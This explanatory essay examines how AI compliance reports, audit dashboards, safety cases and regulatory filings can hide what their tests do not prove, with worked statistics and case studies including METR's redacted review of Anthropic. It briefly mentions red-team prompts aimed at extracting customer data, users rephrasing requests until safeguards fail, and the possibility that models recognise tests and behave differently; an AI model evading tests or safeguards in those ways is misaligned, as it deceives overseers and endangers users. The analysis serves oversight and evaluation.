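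A test could give some supervisors all ten kinds of information and others only the six that one Dutch bank considered relevant to consumer credit. If those given all ten found more faults without rejecting more sound models, supervisors would have good reason to require all ten. If not, the additional information might be making the important information harder to find.

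## How can a compliance report show what it does not prove?

A compliance report can show its limits by stating, beside each result, how many cases the testers tried, what range of outcomes is still possible given those cases, and which situations nobody tested. In user tests published in 2026, people read results off dashboards fairly well but had more trouble working out how much testing a score was based on and what it didn't cover.

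### The forms a report can take

| Form | Example | What a reader may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Privacy: pass" | What the test was, and how narrowly the system passed |
| Score | "Privacy: 82 out of 100" | Which failures cost the points, and how serious they were |
| Dashboard | Scores for privacy, security and toxicity, with an overall gauge | Which weak score the gauge has averaged away |
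| Bias-audit table | The share of each group that a hiring tool selected | Whether a gap is real or due to a small group |
| Written report | Methods, results and limitations over many pages | Which limitation matters most |
| Safety case | A claim, the argument for it and the evidence | Whether the argument skips a step |

Short compliance results save time by leaving out details a reader would need to question them. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplianceAtlas* that AI systems with similar answers on a compliance questionnaire can have different faults. One may have no formal measure of accuracy, another may be tested for accuracy only before release, and a third may be monitored in use without anyone having decided what result would be unacceptable. All three could get the same "fail", although each needs a different fix.

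A "pass" is vague unless the report states what claim the pass supports. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a proper claim as one that names the system, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and the standard for success. For example, testing an image classifier on pictures with a stated amount of random noise supports a claim about that noise, but not about fog. The researchers drew up 43 requirements for such audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that meet the requirements are better.

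As with explanations, one display is unlikely to suit every reader. Each EU country must set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems, by August 2027. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* that an official, a technical tester, a lawyer and a product manager need different views of the same evidence. They based this on the law, consultations and a pilot, but did not test the views on readers. With separate views, a lawyer's simplified page could also omit a warning that appears on the tester's page.

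### What 300 clean tests leave open

Suppose a bank sends its chatbot 300 independent prompts designed to extract other customers' data, and the chatbot never reveals any. The bank can truthfully report a failure rate of 0%. But a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would still get through 300 tests without a failure about once in 20 attempts:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For the bank's 300 tests, that is 1%. If customers send the chatbot 100,000 such prompts a month, the bank can't rule out 1,000 leaks a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

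Even the 1% depends on assumptions. If the bank wrote only 30 different prompts and reworded each one ten times, the results may hardly be independent. In the extreme case, where all ten versions always get the same result, the bank has in effect run only 30 tests, and the limit is close to 10%. If the software that grades the answers detects only half of the leaks, the 1% limit doubles to 2%. The calculation also covers only the kind of prompt that the bank tried, so it doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to a trick that nobody thought of.

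### A ratio that one decision can change

Bias audits often compare selection rates between groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish these ratios from an independent audit.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 candidates from a large group and 3 of 10 from a small one. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so their ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

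| Selected from the small group | Rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 1.00 |

One more selection would raise the ratio from a level that triggers a warning to perfect equality. No ratio in between is possible, so the tool could not have scored just above the warning threshold.

Chance could easily account for the difference. If the tool selected people from both groups at a true rate of 40%, it would pick three or fewer out of ten 38% of the time. A good result would also prove little. A tool that selected the small group at half the true rate, 20%, would still pick four or more out of ten in 12% of samples. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.28 to 1.99 for the ratio of selection rates. With ten times as many candidates in each group and the same rates, the interval would be 0.55 to 1.02, which is still consistent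 with both serious discrimination and none.

A display could put these limits next to the results:

| | Privacy test | Hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | No leak found | Too few candidates to tell |
| Result | 0 leaks in 300 tests | 3 of 10 against 40 of 100, a ratio of 0.75 |
| Still possible | Up to about 10 leaks per 1,000 such prompts | A ratio from 0.28 to 1.99; one more selection would make it 1 |
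| Not tested | Long conversations, other languages | Whether the candidates were equally qualified |
| Next step | 3,000 tests to bring the limit to 1 in 1,000 | Combine several years of data |

The last row matters because an employer that rarely gets applicants from some groups could use "too few to tell" as a permanent excuse. The wording of the verdicts also matters, because readers who see "pass" or "fail" may stop reading there, and neither verdict would be justified here. It would take an experiment to find out whether readers would take in the other rows.

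### What readers got from two dashboards

The French bank BNP Paribas has an internal dashboard for staff who decide whether to deploy a language model. In *VERA* (2026), Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues tested how well people could read it. Ten participants used the raw files from a completed evaluation to answer six factual questions about it, then answered six similar questions with the dashboard. Together, they got 27 of 60 answers right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard.

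| Question | Right from raw files | Right with the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| How many results fall in each band? | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Where does a requirement rank by weakness? | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Which benchmarks lie behind a score? | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| What are the score and its interval? | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| What did the model actually answer? | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| How many benchmarks did the evaluation run? | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

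Most of the gain came from the first two questions, for which the dashboard had already sorted the information. People did worse with the dashboard than with the raw log on the last question, about how much testing took place. The raw log listed the benchmarks line by line, while the dashboard grouped them under the requirements they measured. With ten people, that reversal could be chance, but it led the researchers to recommend keeping both views one click apart.

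The overall gain is also uncertain. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may have helped them with the dashboard, where links also took them straight to the relevant view. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers. The tenth, who worked outside research, got one question right in each condition and gave up on seven of the twelve questions. The study therefore provides no evidence that the tool helps compliance staff, for whom the bank built it. Participants who filled in the questionnaire rated the tool's usefulness at 4.36 out of 5.

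The dashboard opens with a gauge called the Trust Factor, and its arithmetic shows how an overall score can mislead. It combines four scores between 0 and 1:

*Trust Factor = 100 × (0.35 × cyber resilience + 0.25 × toxicity + 0.20 × privacy + 0.20 × robustness)*

Models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4 and Mistral 7B scored 67.0, but Mistral did better on cyber resilience (0.50 against 0.38) and worse on toxicity (0.60 against 0.75). A bank worried about abusive replies should prefer Llama, even though its overall score is slightly lower.

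More than half of each total came from parts that could not distinguish the models. The privacy score was 0.728 for all four models because the test scanned invented banking documents and never involved the model. Robustness was 1.000 for all four because a simpler check had replaced the proper test. Together, these added about 35 points to every gauge. The bank began marking substitute checks on the dashboard after a reviewer mistook such a score for a real measurement, but the mark is in a table further down, where someone who reads only the gauge would miss it.

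In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public dashboard around the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It grades 18 models on four dangers the Code singles out, such as helping with cyber-attacks. The researchers tested each item in several wordings and in a realistic scenario. Readers can switch between the average result and a worst-case view, which counts only the lowest score for each item.

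Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36. That gap would matter to anyone whose users can keep rephrasing a request until it works. Worst-case scores aren't necessarily more accurate than averages, though, because random bad answers and grading errors also lower them. If a model gave a bad answer 10% of the time at random, five independent attempts at each item would produce at least one bad answer for 41% of items.

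Readers can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it, since a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. With safety score *s*, capability *c* and a chosen weight *w*:

*score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w*

For example, a capable model might have *s* = 90 and *c* = 60, and a weak one *s* = 70 and *c* = 20. If capability doesn't count (*w* = 0), the capable model leads by 90 to 70. At *w* = 0.5, it trails by 60 to 75. The ranking depends on a judgement about risk that test results can't settle, and the slider makes that judgement visible.

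In a test of the dashboard, 21 people explored it and then rated how far they agreed with 13 statements. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, and 20 said they knew whether a higher or lower score was better. Only ten said they understood what the score does not represent, the lowest result for any statement. Twelve rated the dashboard's handling of missing evidence highly.

These answers measure confidence, so the number who understood the limits could be higher or lower than ten. Some limits would be hard for any visitor to guess. A person compared 96 rewritten test items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the items about manipulation did. A manipulation score may therefore partly measure something else. Emmerson and colleagues disclose this in their paper, but readers who need the warning are more likely to see it if it is beside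 the score.

### When AI drafts the audit

A report can also fail to show who made its judgements. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. One AI agent suggested attacks, another judged whether the chatbot had failed, and a third drafted the report. The students were supposed to make the final decisions.

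The average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when students had AI help. But the students decided which attacks counted as successes, and when they had help, they read the AI's verdict first. When the judging agent reported a failure, the students chose the same failure category as the agent 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

The agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the students counted only 51 attacks as successful. They also rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. Some of that increase may reflect better attacks. But a manager comparing the two sets of records could conclude that the chatbot had become far more dangerous, even though only the auditing method had changed.

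Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shops then worked with the results. They wanted to know what the audit had covered, and whether they could replay an attack after a repair to check that it no longer worked. They also wanted evidence about the auditing agents, such as when the attacks were last updated. The researchers recommend that each record state which parts an agent wrote, what the human changed and which software versions were used. A reader could then see that 150 of the reports were unedited and treat them as AI output with a human signature.

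### Safety cases and labels

A safety case gives the reader an argument to inspect. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For the bank's chatbot, it might run as follows:

1. **Claim:** the chatbot leaks data in fewer than 1% of attempts to extract it.
2. **Argument:** the test prompts resemble what attackers will try, they are independent, and the grading software notices leaks.
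3. **Evidence:** no leaks in 300 tests, a comparison of the prompts with real attacks, and a human check of the grading.

If a report gives only "0%", readers can't see the second step. When that step is written out, they can see that the claim fails if the prompts are unrealistic, and can ask for the comparison with real attacks. Good safety cases also state what would make the conclusion false.

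Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, sets out eight claims, then lists limitations and matters outside its scope. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims use the weaker ratings "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. One listed limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That could undermine more than one line of evidence, so a careful reader would ask which claims it affects.

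Nobody appears to have tested how many reviewers find faults planted in AI safety cases. The closest evidence suggests that the faults would be hard to find. Readers of a language model's reasoning missed most omitted steps, and a safety case is much longer.

Expert reviewers with time and access can better judge what a report proves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI automating AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a survey of how Anthropic used its own model weak evidence because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it the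 survey questions in a nonpublic document. Someone with only the published report would have found it harder to judge the survey.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about data protection but would help less with worries about how well a system performs. Because the study measured trust rather than judgement, it gives no evidence that a label helps people recognise a system that should not have received one.

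### What frontier developers must report

The EU and California now require developers of the most capable models to report on severe risks, but differ in who can read the details.

In the EU, the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce those risks. They can show that they do this by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, which must explain why they consider its risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, they provide at least five random samples of test inputs and model outputs so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

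California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, emphasizes publication more. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

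The Code comes closest to requiring a report to show its limits, because the report must state the conditions under which a justification would fail. But the people outside the AI Office who could test those conditions may never see them. California's redaction rule helps because readers learn that something is missing, although a summary can leave out a great deal without redacting anything.

Some developers are also changing their internal reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

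### An outside reader and redacted evidence

If the best evidence is confidential, a developer can show it to an outside reviewer who then reports to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

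METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it said it removed this evidence because the information could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

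The public evidence supports a weaker conclusion. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can therefore check that progress has probably sped up, but they have to rely on METR for much of the case that it has doubled. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

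Outside access also showed how a public report can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording presented an uncertain estimate close to two as definitely below it.

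That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Statements about access help readers decide how much weight to give such reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's own report, and that the company could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A badge that said "independently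 reviewed" would not distinguish the first review, which had little access but withheld nothing, from the November assessment, which had deep access but withheld a lot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A second reader with the power to demand documents would help, since outsiders currently depend on one organisation, chosen with the developer's consent, for their account of the evidence.

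### Millions of standard reasons

A reporting system can collect a huge number of reasons without giving anyone much to check. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a reason when they remove or restrict content. Since September 2023, they have also had to file these reasons in a public database run by the European Commission. Platforms fill in most of each entry by choosing from fixed options for details such as the type of violation, the action taken and whether software made the decision.

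In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. Reading one day's entries at ten seconds each would take more than 1,200 people a full working day, so only software can examine them all. Standard options make the entries readable by software, but they also let a platform file the same reason millions of times.

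The researchers found that platforms had only partly followed the database's structure and that a notable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies. For example, its entries listed no automated decisions, although its own transparency report described automated moderation. Kaushal and colleagues carried out a separate legal and statistical analysis of 131 million entries from November 2023, *Automated Transparency* (2024), and concluded that the structure itself left platforms too much discretion over what to disclose.

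Because the database does not contain the posts, both teams could only compare entries with one another and with other documents. They could catch a platform contradicting itself, but not one that consistently gave a false reason. An official with access to the posts could check for false reasons using a modest random sample. If all 300 entries in a sample gave the right reason, probably no more than about 1% of that platform's entries would be wrong, although 1% of a hundred million entries is still a million false explanations.
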